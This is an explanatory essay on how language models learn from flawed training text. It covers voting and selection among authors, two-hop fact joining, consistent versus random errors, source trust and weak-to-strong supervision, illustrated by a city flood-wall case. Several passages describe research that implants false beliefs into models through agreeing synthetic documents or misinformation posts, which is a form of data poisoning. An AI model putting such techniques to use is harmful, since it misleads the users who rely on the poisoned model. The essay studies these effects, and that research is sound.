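On specialist subjects most people share the same misconceptions, so a vote gives the wrong answer by a large majority. A model can still do well if those who hold these misconceptions write little about the subject. Abreu and colleagues' condition for two authors (Theorem 2.1) is necessary but not sufficient, and their proof shows why.

Write r_a and r_b for the two authors' expected scores on a question, and g_a and g_b for their shares of the text on it. At temperature 1 the model's expected score on the question is g_a r_a + g_b r_b. Subtracting r_a and averaging over the test shows that the model beats author a only if

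E[g_b (r_b − r_a)] > 0.

By the same steps, it beats author b only if

E[g_a (r_a − r_b)] > 0.

The theorem's condition is the sum of these two inequalities. This condition isn't sufficient because the sum can be positive even when one of its parts is negative.

In the earlier example, the two authors scored 60 and 80, and each wrote 60 percent of the text on the questions that only that author could answer. Compared with the weaker author, the model gains 24 points on the questions only the stronger author could answer and loses 8 on those only the weaker author could answer, so it is 16 points ahead. Compared with the stronger author, it gains 12 and loses 16, so it is 4 points behind. The two differences add up to 16 − 4 = 12, which satisfies the theorem even though the model scores below the stronger author.

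Lowering the temperature far enough makes the model in this example give its most probable answer. At least 60 percent of the text supports the right answer on every question, so the model scores 100.

Low temperature can help even if experts don't write more about their own subjects, provided that other people's mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. Proposition 4 of Zhang and colleagues covers authors who are perfect in one field each and guess at random in the rest. With ten such authors and twenty possible answers, each author scores 14.5 percent on a test that covers the ten fields equally. In their combined text, the right answer to any question also has a 14.5 percent share, while each wrong answer has 4.5 percent. The low-temperature model chooses the most common answer, so it gets every question right. If the nine non-experts shared a misconception instead of guessing,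 their wrong answer would have a 90 percent share and the model would choose it.

Abreu and colleagues tested selection on their network of invented facts, which they divided into 5,000 areas of expertise. Each author knew only a small part of the whole, either 1 percent or 10 percent, and was more accurate in some areas than in others. A setting called α controlled how far authors kept to what they knew. An author with accuracy s in an area wrote down a given fact from it with probability

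p = αs + (1 − α).

Authors write about each area in proportion to how well they know it when α = 1, and about all areas equally when α = 0. The researchers varied α between 0.8 and 1 and trained GPT-2 on a million paragraphs for each setting. With enough authors, the model came close to perfect accuracy at both levels of coverage, even when each author knew only a hundredth of the facts. Its accuracy improved as α rose.

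This striking result probably depends partly on the errors being scattered. Suppose each author knows an area either completely or not at all. At a coverage of 1 percent and α = 0.8, one author in every hundred knows a given fact and always writes it, while about twenty of the others write about it anyway. If their wrong answers differ, the right answer can still be the most common once there are enough authors. If they all believe the same wrong thing, the wrong answer outnumbers the right one by about twenty to one, and α would have to be about 0.99 for the right answer to come first. The paper presents selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but its account of the experiment mentions no step that made the wrong answers agree.

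Selection could help with the city's conflicting grant rules. Lawyers write most of the text on whether a guidance note can override an ordinance, so a model that has learned from them may know which rule applies to the tenant in the basement. Selection wouldn't correct the flood frequency. Hydrologists write the most about that subject, but this city's hydrologists copied the figure from the old study, so a model that follows the right people still gets the wrong number. Selection also can't settle the choice between the port and the old quarter, because there may be no right author to follow.

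### Joining facts that no author had joined

Suppose a drainage report in the city's files mentions that the old quarter's storm drains empty into the river. A different engineer's drawing of the proposed wall shows the drain outlets closing whenever the river is high. Neither document mentions pumps, but together they imply that rain falling during a flood will have nowhere to go. A model that combined the two documents would fill this gap in the record.

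Researchers study the simplest version of this with two-hop questions. Abreu and colleagues' network includes the facts that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss and that Morrathis Voidstrider is the head of government there. The two-hop question is "Who governs the place where Glimmerhold died?" Galadron Abyss, which links the two facts, is called the bridge entity.

Their experiment went as follows.

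1. Each simulated author knew the facts in one area and made no mistakes.
2. The authors wrote six million paragraphs of single facts.
3. The training text also included up to 80,000 two-hop statements in which both facts belonged to the same author, so that the model could learn what such a question asks for.
4. The test questions, about 65,000 of them, each needed facts from two different authors.

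The researchers used a larger model, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, because this task is harder. It learned the single facts almost perfectly. When it had to answer immediately, it got 34 percent of the two-hop questions right, compared with 20 percent for a shortcut that needs no reasoning, such as always naming the most common answer of the right kind. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop statements in the training text. Writing the single facts in more varied language raised accuracy to 37 percent, while rephrasing the two-hop statements made no difference. When the model first wrote down the bridge entity, it got more than 60 percent right.

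Abreu and colleagues also explain why a model might learn to join facts at all. It could memorize every two-hop statement separately, or it could store the single facts once and look them up twice. If training favors the simpler solution, the model will choose the second method when

|D| ≥ |F| + κ,

where |D| is the number of different two-hop statements in the training text, |F| is the number of single facts and κ is a fixed cost for learning to chain two lookups. Highly connected entities help to satisfy this. One that appears at the end of three facts and the start of four gives twelve possible chains from only seven facts.

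With 80,000 statements and 54,500 facts, the experiment seems to have met this condition unless κ is large, yet the model still failed on two thirds of the questions. Real training evidently doesn't fully match the argument's assumptions. The condition is also hard for policy documents to meet, because it requires many worked examples in which authors already join facts of the relevant kind.

A model can join facts only if they are somewhere in the text. If no document records where the storm drains go, no chain of facts leads to the pumps. The model might be able to work out the flood frequency if the files contain the river's highest level for each year, but it would need to do statistics on dozens of readings. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

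### How well larger models join separate facts

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without reasoning through both steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may appear together so often in training data that a model gives the right country without working out the year. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions where the person or thing a question starts from might have appeared with the answer in training.

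Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They taught four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, who was married to whom in a fictional saga and, in separate documents, where each spouse was born. The models saw 450 worked examples of the two-hop question "In which city was this person's spouse born?" and were then asked it about 243 new couples. The models recalled the single facts very well, and generally answered the two-hop question correctly when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

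The researchers tried to help by making Llama store the first fact in its earlier layers and the second in its later ones, so that it could look them up in the right order. They also trained it directly to represent the spouse internally when processing the question. Neither method worked. Putting both facts in the same training document or in the question did help. Llama could also sometimes answer without written reasoning when one of the facts was real and came from pretraining. For instance, after learning that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favorite language. It got about 20 percent of such questions right on average, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

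So a model joins two facts more easily if a person has already put them side by side. This seriously limits its ability to find connections across a city's archive that officials have missed.

Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch point to a cause. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model could combine two facts only if the second had the same role in the training data as other facts used as second steps. It always failed when the second fact came from a group that appeared in the training text only as single statements.

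Their explanation concerns how a transformer passes information through its layers. The lower layers correctly turned "the place where Glimmerhold died" into an internal representation of that place. The upper layers then had to look up a fact about it, which they had never needed to do when the model was learning single facts. In that training, the lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers only had to turn it into a word. Balesni and colleagues had similarly suggested that a model learns the bridge entity as an answer to give and then can't use it to start another lookup.

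In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, running the same layers twice largely fixed the problem, because the second pass could treat the result of the first as a new question. Other work makes this fix look less dependable. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer and one with repeated layers both answered almost none of them. Two versions of Zhang and Chen's own design, which passes the bridge entity to the second round as a word, answered nearly all of them after training on the answers alone. When they trained the design to predict every word, as developers do in pretraining, its accuracy on these questions rose and then fell, even though the model could still recall both facts.

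Increasing scale improves multi-hop reasoning slowly. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models need lots of training data to do so. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which seven short sentences in the prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three others were born in the same years as them, and asked for a birth year. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3 percent. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 percent, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. No other design tested reliably beat guessing.

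Irrelevant material caused trouble in earlier work too. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that language models tended to guess at random when the prompt included distracting premises. A three-layer transformer trained specifically on the task also guessed at first, but its accuracy then rose abruptly to 100 percent. Transformers can therefore learn to ignore distractions, given enough training on that problem.

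### Written reasoning and real archives

Most of these failures occur when a model must answer immediately, but current models usually reason in writing first. Abreu and colleagues point out that once the model names the bridge entity, the problem becomes one of selection again, because the model then has to recall two ordinary facts, each of which some author knew. Written reasoning therefore removes much of the difficulty when the question itself specifies the steps.

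Two-hop tests always specify which links to follow. The council's question, "Should we build the wall?", mentions neither drains nor rain, so the model has to think of asking where the rainwater will go. A good score on two-hop tests is therefore weak evidence that a model would have mentioned the pumps. General knowledge may help more than the city's own files. If reports from other cities describe pumps behind flood walls, the model can learn to look for drains whenever someone proposes a wall.

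Broader tests suggest that combining information is still difficult for strong models. *Relay-Bench* (2026) tests models on questions that require combining reasoning from several fields. The three models tested averaged 33.3 percent on these questions and 42.9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test known for its difficulty. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of combining fields.

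*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test from the software company Databricks, comes closest to testing models on a government archive. Its 133 questions are about the US Treasury's bulletins, which span nearly a century and contain 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. In March 2026, leading models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered fewer than 5 percent of the questions correctly from memory, and fewer than 12 percent with web access. AI agents given the bulletins averaged 34.1 percent.

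Newer models may do better. Some of the errors came from trouble reading old tables and had little to do with joining facts, since the agents' scores rose by 16.1 percent in relative terms, or roughly five points, when they were given documents with the layout already worked out. Still, the difference between 5 and 34 percent is a practical reason to give a model the city's files when asking about the wall, even if it has already trained on them.

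## Contradictions and shared errors in the training text

Voting doesn't help when the documents split evenly between two answers or when most of them share a mistake. Training might still favor true statements, perhaps because they follow from a few rules while false ones have to be memorized one at a time. If so, a model could correct errors that a vote would miss.

Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on mathematics that was half wrong. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Krestnikov withdrew several of its original claims in the current version.

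### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

A program wrote 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with solutions worked out in steps. Every problem appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov compared two kinds of wrong solution:

- Random errors replaced a step with a plausible but incorrect result. For example, 6x + 15 − 4x became 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. The next problem had a different slip.
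- Consistent errors applied the same false rule to every problem of a type. For example, a(b + c) always became ab + c, so 3(2x + 5) came out as 6x + 5.

Researchers usually test which solution a model favors by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This pairwise test overstates how strongly the model favors correct solutions. Suppose a solution can go wrong in twelve ways, which is about the average in these problems, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions contain an error. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each of the twelve wrong ones about 4 percent. The correct solution is then more probable than any single wrong one, even though the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training text.

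Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong solutions:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false_i)),

where the sum runs over every wrong solution the program could have written for that problem. The copying model now scores 50 percent, however many forms the error can take. This is the null, the score of a model that can do the mathematics but has no preference for the correct solution. A higher score means that training has moved probability toward the correct solution beyond what the frequencies explain.

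| Parameters | Pairwise test, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, consistent errors (solutions of equal length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

When choosing between correct solutions and random errors, the largest of these models assigned 59.0 percent of the probability to the correct solution, nine points above the null. On the pairwise test, the same model scored 37 points above chance, about four times that margin.

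The smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions. Their low scores don't mean that they favored errors, because small models also assign probability to solutions that never appeared in training. When Krestnikov trained models on related problems without any errors, the smallest gave the correct answers only 64.1 percent of its probability, compared with 99.7 percent for the largest. On a second set of problems, where right and wrong solutions did not come in pairs, the preference appeared from 12 million parameters upward and reached 59.4 percent at 86 million. The results from the two sets therefore match for the largest model but not for the smaller ones.

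No model favored the true solutions when the false rules were consistent. Scores were a little below 50 percent, mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings automatically get more probability. The result held for models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. It also held for Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version.

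One false rule did fare worse than the correct solution. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the solution correct. Against this rule, the correct solution scored 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 percent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so nobody yet knows which properties allow a false rule to survive training.

Changing the mix of right and wrong solutions made the contrast between consistent and random errors clearer. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the training solutions followed the consistent false rule, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent did. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36.1 percent of the probability, well above the 20 percent it would have given by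 copying the proportions in the training data.

When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their most probable solution, the one trained on random errors solved 52.8 percent of the test problems and the one trained on consistent errors solved 35.5 percent. Much of this gap could come from the voting effect, because only the random errors split the wrong votes among different answers.

### Errors that follow a pattern

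Many real errors follow a pattern but aren't the same in every case. A city's engineers might underestimate costs only on large contracts, or only when a certain supplier is involved. Krestnikov studied a simple version of such errors with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong solutions, and Krestnikov varied how the program chose which one to put in the training text.

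When the program chose at random, the correct solution held about 55 percent of the probability, five points above the null. In another version, the program added one of ten fixed amounts to a product, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem. A model can learn that pattern, and the correct solution's share fell to about 43 percent, seven points below the null. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 48 or 49 percent. When it depended on all the numbers in a way no model learned, the share rose above the null again.

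This result may mean only that the models became less sure of the correct arithmetic, not that they came to favor the false system. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct solution still beat the specific wrong solution that fit the pattern, by about 65 to 35. Krestnikov could not separate the two explanations because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities and the models no longer exist. The random and patterned versions also used different problems.

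### Why compression remains unproven as the cause

The paper's title refers to compression, the idea that originally motivated it. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, since predictable text takes less space to store. Random errors have to be stored one by one, while a consistent false rule takes about as little space as the correct one. If compression explains the preference for truth, that preference should be stronger when the false system takes more space to describe.

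The first version of the paper claimed to show this, mainly using texts in which each problem's error followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. With two rules instead of one, the smallest model's pairwise score rose from 47 to 79 percent, but the share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The increase in the pairwise score came entirely from dividing the wrong answers between two rules.

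Krestnikov then varied the number of constants in a single false rule from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent when measured only against the wrong solution in the training text, as the theory predicts. It fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent when measured against every wrong solution the rule could have produced. A model that hasn't learned the constants spreads its guesses over many wrong answers, so the narrower measure makes it appear to prefer the right one.

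Krestnikov withdrew three claims as a result: that the preference grows with the length of the false system's description, that consistent false rules do slightly better than correct ones, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. Compression could still be part of the explanation. A learnable pattern is easier to predict and also takes less space to store, so the last-digit experiment is consistent with either explanation. Architecture may matter too. In one comparison of models of roughly the same size, one built like GPT-2 scored 51.2 percent against random errors, barely above the null, while one with a newer design scored 56.8 percent.

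### How much random noise a model can tolerate

Experiments on ordinary text also suggest that random errors do little lasting harm. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text in which half of the tokens it had to predict were random. Its average penalty on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

Perfect imitation of the training text would produce almost exactly this increase. A model that had learned clean text just as well but set aside half its probability for random tokens would give each real token half as much probability as before, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the penalty. The noise is spread over tens of thousands of tokens, so low-temperature sampling should remove most of it.

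Peng and Jin trained for longer to keep the amount of clean text constant, but they reached a similar conclusion in a second experiment where noise displaced clean text. They also tested errors that were less random by having a partly trained model write the flawed target texts. With half of the targets flawed, the penalty rose by 31.5 percent for translating short passages but by only 17.9 percent for summarizing news articles. They attribute the difference to the longer source texts in the summarizing task, which leave less room for a flawed target to mislead the model. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two tasks also differ in other ways.

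Mathematical work on deliberately chosen errors is less reassuring. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that sees an endless list of sentences from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid ones. An adversary can leave out valid sentences and insert invalid ones. The paper proves that the learner can succeed for every countable collection of candidate languages only if the proportion of contaminated examples shrinks toward zero.

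Suppose half the list is invalid because its sentences alternate forever between two languages that have no sentences in common. Either language could be the real one, and nothing in the list shows which. Krestnikov's consistent false rules put a model in a similar position, because the text contains two orderly systems in equal amounts and nothing in it shows which one is mathematics. Random tokens are much easier to handle because they don't form a competing system.

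### Misconceptions that many sources share

Krestnikov describes the consistent false rules as a controlled version of what researchers had already seen with real misconceptions. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common false beliefs. Language models repeated these beliefs, and larger models did so more often. Larger models fit their training text more closely, including its errors.

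The models in that study predate the routine use of post-training, so the trend with size may not hold today. Post-training removes some common misconceptions, as Kalai and colleagues noted. But TruthfulQA could mark the models' answers only because somebody had already established the right ones. Developers can train a model not to repeat an error only if they know it is an error, so they can't do this for the city's flood figure, which nobody at the city knows is wrong.

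Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, show that a modern model can firmly absorb an error when its sources agree. They further trained Llama 3.3 70B, which was already post-trained, on 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One false claim was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.

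When the false claim was plausible, as a flood probability of 1 in 100 would be, the model usually applied it in related tasks and defended it over four rounds of argument with another model. Telling the model that its recent training had included something false helped only slightly, and more time to reason didn't help much either. A reasoning model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F recalled that 350°F was the common advice, considered both and chose 450°F. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance, held up much worse under scrutiny.

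A model may repeat an error when asked about it directly without relying on it much in its decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and found that the models gave the false answer to direct questions 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In a card game where the right choice depended on the same facts, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on truthful documents. Slocum and colleagues found a much stronger influence on practical tasks. The variety of their documents may explain some of the difference, because in their tests more varied documents hardly affected direct answers but greatly increased the use of a claim in indirect reasoning.

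Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts that exaggerated the role of arson in Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Models trained on the posts said that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the inflated number of arrests. In a further test, models trained on misleading wording made the same claim when the text always gave the figure as 24. A model trained on a city's reports might have the same problem if the city corrected a number but left the surrounding argument alone.

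### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A careful reader of the city's files would discount a consultant whose earlier forecasts had all failed. A model that learned to do the same could resist a widespread error if the sources repeating it had a poor record on other matters. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tests whether ordinary training produces this ability.

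1. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about them. For example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen".
2. The same training text included statements of who each alias referred to. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which acted as the name of its source. Statements from the first source always agreed with the answers, and statements from the second never did.
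3. They trained the model further on statements about new aliases from both sources, this time without any questions or answers that could reveal who was right.
4. They asked the model about the new aliases. It answered more accurately about those introduced by the first source.

The strings had no meaning before the experiment, so the model must have learned from the first round of training which source was more useful. The effect was small but statistically clear. It became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that a model infers how reliable a source is from what would best explain the rest of its training data.

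Learned trust can also spread errors. In a variation where the first source was right 95 percent of the time and the second was wrong 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed the first source's false statements more than the second source's true ones. If the city's engineering office is usually right, a model could give more weight to its one wrong flood figure.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no settled explanation for the effect, and they studied it only on artificial data. One result doesn't fit their account well. When they asked the model directly for the person behind an alias, it did better on aliases from a new source than on aliases from the source that had always been right.

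Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their 70-billion-parameter model. They rewrote their false documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, but this didn't change how far the model adopted the claim. Whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly mattered much more. The two studies are compatible because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' training text included answers that showed which sources were reliable, while Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed and so gave no reason to trust one source over another.

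*The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that most models are pretrained on documents without any record of where they came from, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by style. Developers can add each document's web address to the training text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens performed as well as one trained on 100 billion tokens without the addresses, but labeling documents with a quality score had no noticeable effect.

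The addresses may help by grouping related documents, and not by teaching the model which sources to trust. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) supports this explanation, reporting that scrambled addresses worked as well as readable ones. This doesn't rule out learned trust, since a scrambled address still identifies a source and the strings in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment were meaningless too. But nobody has shown that adding addresses makes a model more skeptical of bad sources.

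Warning a model that a source is unreliable doesn't reliably stop the source from influencing it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a predictor's answer. Both moved toward that answer even when they were told in the prompt that the predictor was no better than chance or always wrong.

### Repeated doctrine in policy documents

People who write government documents often copy earlier ones deliberately. An agency adopts another agency's guidance, consultants reuse earlier reports, and officials repeat the figure in the last budget because they would have to explain a change. A mistaken doctrine can therefore appear in much the same form across many agencies. In training, it resembles Krestnikov's consistent false rule more than the random errors, so there is little to push a model away from it.

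The city's flood figure would be harder for a model to correct than the false rules were. Half of the solutions in Krestnikov's main experiment were correct, but none of the city's reports give the true chance of 1 in 30. Even if a model favored correct answers as strongly as Krestnikov's models did when the errors were random, the reports would contain no correct figure for it to favor.

The two grant rules are more like the errors that follow a learnable pattern. If the housing office always follows the 2019 note and the legal office always follows the ordinance, a model can learn to predict each office's answer. It then predicts the files better, but this doesn't show whether the tenant in the basement qualifies.

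The results from small models doing arithmetic support part of this inference, because pretraining also scores a large model on policy text by how well it predicts the words. The experiments with Llama 3.3 70B also show that a much larger model can absorb a plausible false claim when its training documents agree. The nine-point advantage over random errors comes from artificial mathematics, so it might be larger, smaller or absent in policy text. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models and leaves open what happens when real bodies of knowledge compete.

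The arithmetic may also make consistent errors look harder to correct than they are, because little else in the training text depended on the false answers. A wrong flood frequency can be checked against insurance claims, road closures and river measurements. When Krestnikov added steps that checked the false results against other kinds of problem, the correct solution's success rate in the pairwise test rose from 47.2 to 70.9 percent in the smallest model and from 51.4 to 60.5 percent at 86 million parameters. These figures are only suggestive, since the pairwise test had proved misleading elsewhere and Krestnikov did not measure the share. Slocum and colleagues' experiment points the same way, because the false law of gravity, which conflicts with much else in a model's training text, took only a weak hold.

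Whether a false doctrine survives training may therefore depend on how much independent evidence the text contains about its consequences. Thirty years of river readings could provide evidence against the flood figure. But if the city's files also contained the claim that grants encourage people to stay in dangerous houses, and nobody had recorded where grant recipients later lived, a model would have nothing to check that claim against.

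## Learning from supervisors weaker than the model

In post-training, developers rely on labels (example answers and ratings) from people and, increasingly, from other models. A rater with no engineering training can't tell whether a plan for pumps would work, and the model may already know more about pumps than the rater does. The question is whether training on the rater's flawed labels pulls the model down to the rater's level.

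### The experiment with small and large models

It is hard to test with people whether a model can learn from supervisors weaker than itself, because where the model knows more than its raters, nobody has the right answers to score it against. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model as a stand-in for the human. The study, done at OpenAI, used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used roughly ten million times as much computing as the smallest.

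1. They trained a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labeled new examples, mistakes included, and a larger model, the strong student, trained on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the larger model can do.

They then calculated how much of the distance between supervisor and ceiling the student had covered:

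performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 80 and the ceiling model 90, the student has recovered (80 − 60) / (90 − 60), or about 67 percent, of the gap. A student that matched its supervisor would recover none of it. The measure is a poor guide to the size of the improvement, since a student that scores 61.5, with a supervisor at 60 and a ceiling of 62, recovers 75 percent.

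Burns and colleagues found that student models outperformed their weaker supervisors in almost every combination of model sizes, and named this weak-to-strong generalization. How much better the students did depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an inference follows | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A training penalty that favors the student's own confident answers |
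| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size | A chain of intermediate models, each teaching the next |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra practice at predicting the text of the answers |

The poor result on preferences matters most in practice, because developers use predictions of preferences to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues had no explanation for it. The "correct" labels in that task were the raters' choices, so even the ceiling measures only agreement with raters, not whether the answers they preferred were true.

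The good results on language tasks may overstate how well the method works. People had probably discussed many of the same questions in the pretraining text, so the student had in effect already seen competent answers. To check this, the researchers used an old image classifier that was right 56.6 percent of the time to supervise a vision model that had never trained on any labels. The student reached 64.2 percent against a ceiling of 74.9, recovering 41.5 percent of the gap, so prior exposure to labeled answers can't fully explain the method's success.

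### Why a student can beat its teacher

Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator can't beat its best author, and a similar limit applies here. With unlimited data, a student that fits its supervisor's labels exactly will only match the supervisor's score. To do better, the student must depart from those labels, mostly where they are wrong.

Pretraining makes it likely that a model can outperform a weaker supervisor. Suppose a clerk marks 1,000 grant applications as eligible or not and gets some wrong. A model already trained on a lot of text about eligibility rules only has to infer what the clerk is trying to do, not learn the rules from the clerk's labels. Burns and colleagues found evidence for this using a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from a model's internal numbers. When trained on correct labels, the probe was right 72 percent of the time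 on an untouched model and 78 percent on one that had first been trained on the weak supervisor's labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent. So training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the model's internal numbers, and the probe was right more often than the model's own answers were.

The supervisor's mistakes are also harder to learn than the task. To reproduce them, the student must learn to predict where a small model goes wrong, and those errors may follow no simple rule. Larger students repeated the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, though they had more capacity to memorize them.

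With more training, the student starts to copy its supervisor. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 points to the gap recovered on language tasks and 5 on preferences, but the researchers could find the peak only by checking against correct answers.

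Their most effective remedy on language tasks needs no correct answers. It replaces the supervisor's label with a blend:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the supervisor gives "eligible" a probability of 0.7 and the student leans towards "not eligible", which counts as 0. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so training now pushes the student further towards "not eligible". This method raised the typical recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it sometimes made results worse when the two models were close in size. It also depends on the student being right when it disagrees with the supervisor, and it would reinforce any misconception the student picked up in pretraining.

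*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates how much early stopping can achieve in a simplified neural network. A student that trains forever ends up with exactly the teacher's error, while stopping at the right time can at best reduce the error to the square of the teacher's. If the teacher misses 10 percent of what there is to explain, the student therefore misses at least 1 percent. The student can reach that limit only when the target is simple, because the parts of a more complicated target may need different stopping times.

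### A worked case in linear regression

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can outperform its teacher without the advantages of pretraining, extra capacity or early stopping, provided it sees few enough examples.

Both models in their setting predict a number by multiplying each of p measurements by a coefficient and adding the results. The teacher fits its coefficients to noisy records. The student trains only on m new cases, each labeled with the teacher's prediction. If several sets of coefficients fit those predictions perfectly, the student uses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

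In a version with two measurements, flood damage to a house depends on the depth of the water but not on the distance to the nearest bus stop, with both measured as differences from their averages. The true coefficients are 2 and 0, but noise in the teacher's records has led it to estimate 2 and 1. Across houses, depth has a variance of 9 and distance has a variance of 1. A model's expected squared error is the sum, over both measurements, of the variance times the squared error in the coefficient. For the teacher, this is 9 × 0² + 1 × 1² = 1.

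- The student sees one house, with depth 3 and distance 1. The teacher predicts 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7.
- Many pairs of coefficients give 7 for this house. The smallest pair is 7 × (3, 1) / (3² + 1²), or 2.1 and 0.7.
- The student's error is 9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.7² = 0.58, which is lower than the teacher's.
- Now the student sees a second house, with depth 3 and distance −1, for which the teacher predicts 5. Only the coefficients 2 and 1 fit both houses, so the student has become an exact copy of the teacher.

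One example gave the student too little information to reproduce the teacher, and most of what it lost was the false coefficient on the measurement that hardly varies. But the procedure doesn't distinguish false coefficients from true ones. If distance mattered and the true coefficients were 2 and 1, the student would still arrive at 2.1 and 0.7 and would be worse than its teacher, which would be perfect.

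In general, the student copies the teacher exactly once it has as many teacher-labeled examples as there are measurements. With fewer examples, it keeps a random part of what the teacher learned, weighted towards measurements that vary a lot. If all measurements vary equally, signal and noise shrink together and the student gains nothing. In one simulation with 400 measurements and a teacher trained on 200 records, the student did worse than the teacher with fewer than about 17 examples and better with more, but its advantage faded as the number approached 400. In other simulations with noisier records, even very small samples helped. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a 2025 study of language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws*, in which adding teacher-labeled examples also eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

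The assumptions leave out most of what matters for policy. The noise in the teacher's records is random, with no consistent bias for the student to pick up. The student has no prior knowledge, the true rule is a weighted sum, and finding the best number of examples requires knowing how noisy the teacher's records were. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also attribute the gain in linear regression to filtering out noise, in their case noise left over from the way the teacher trained. Neither theory offers a reason to expect a student to avoid errors that its teacher makes consistently.

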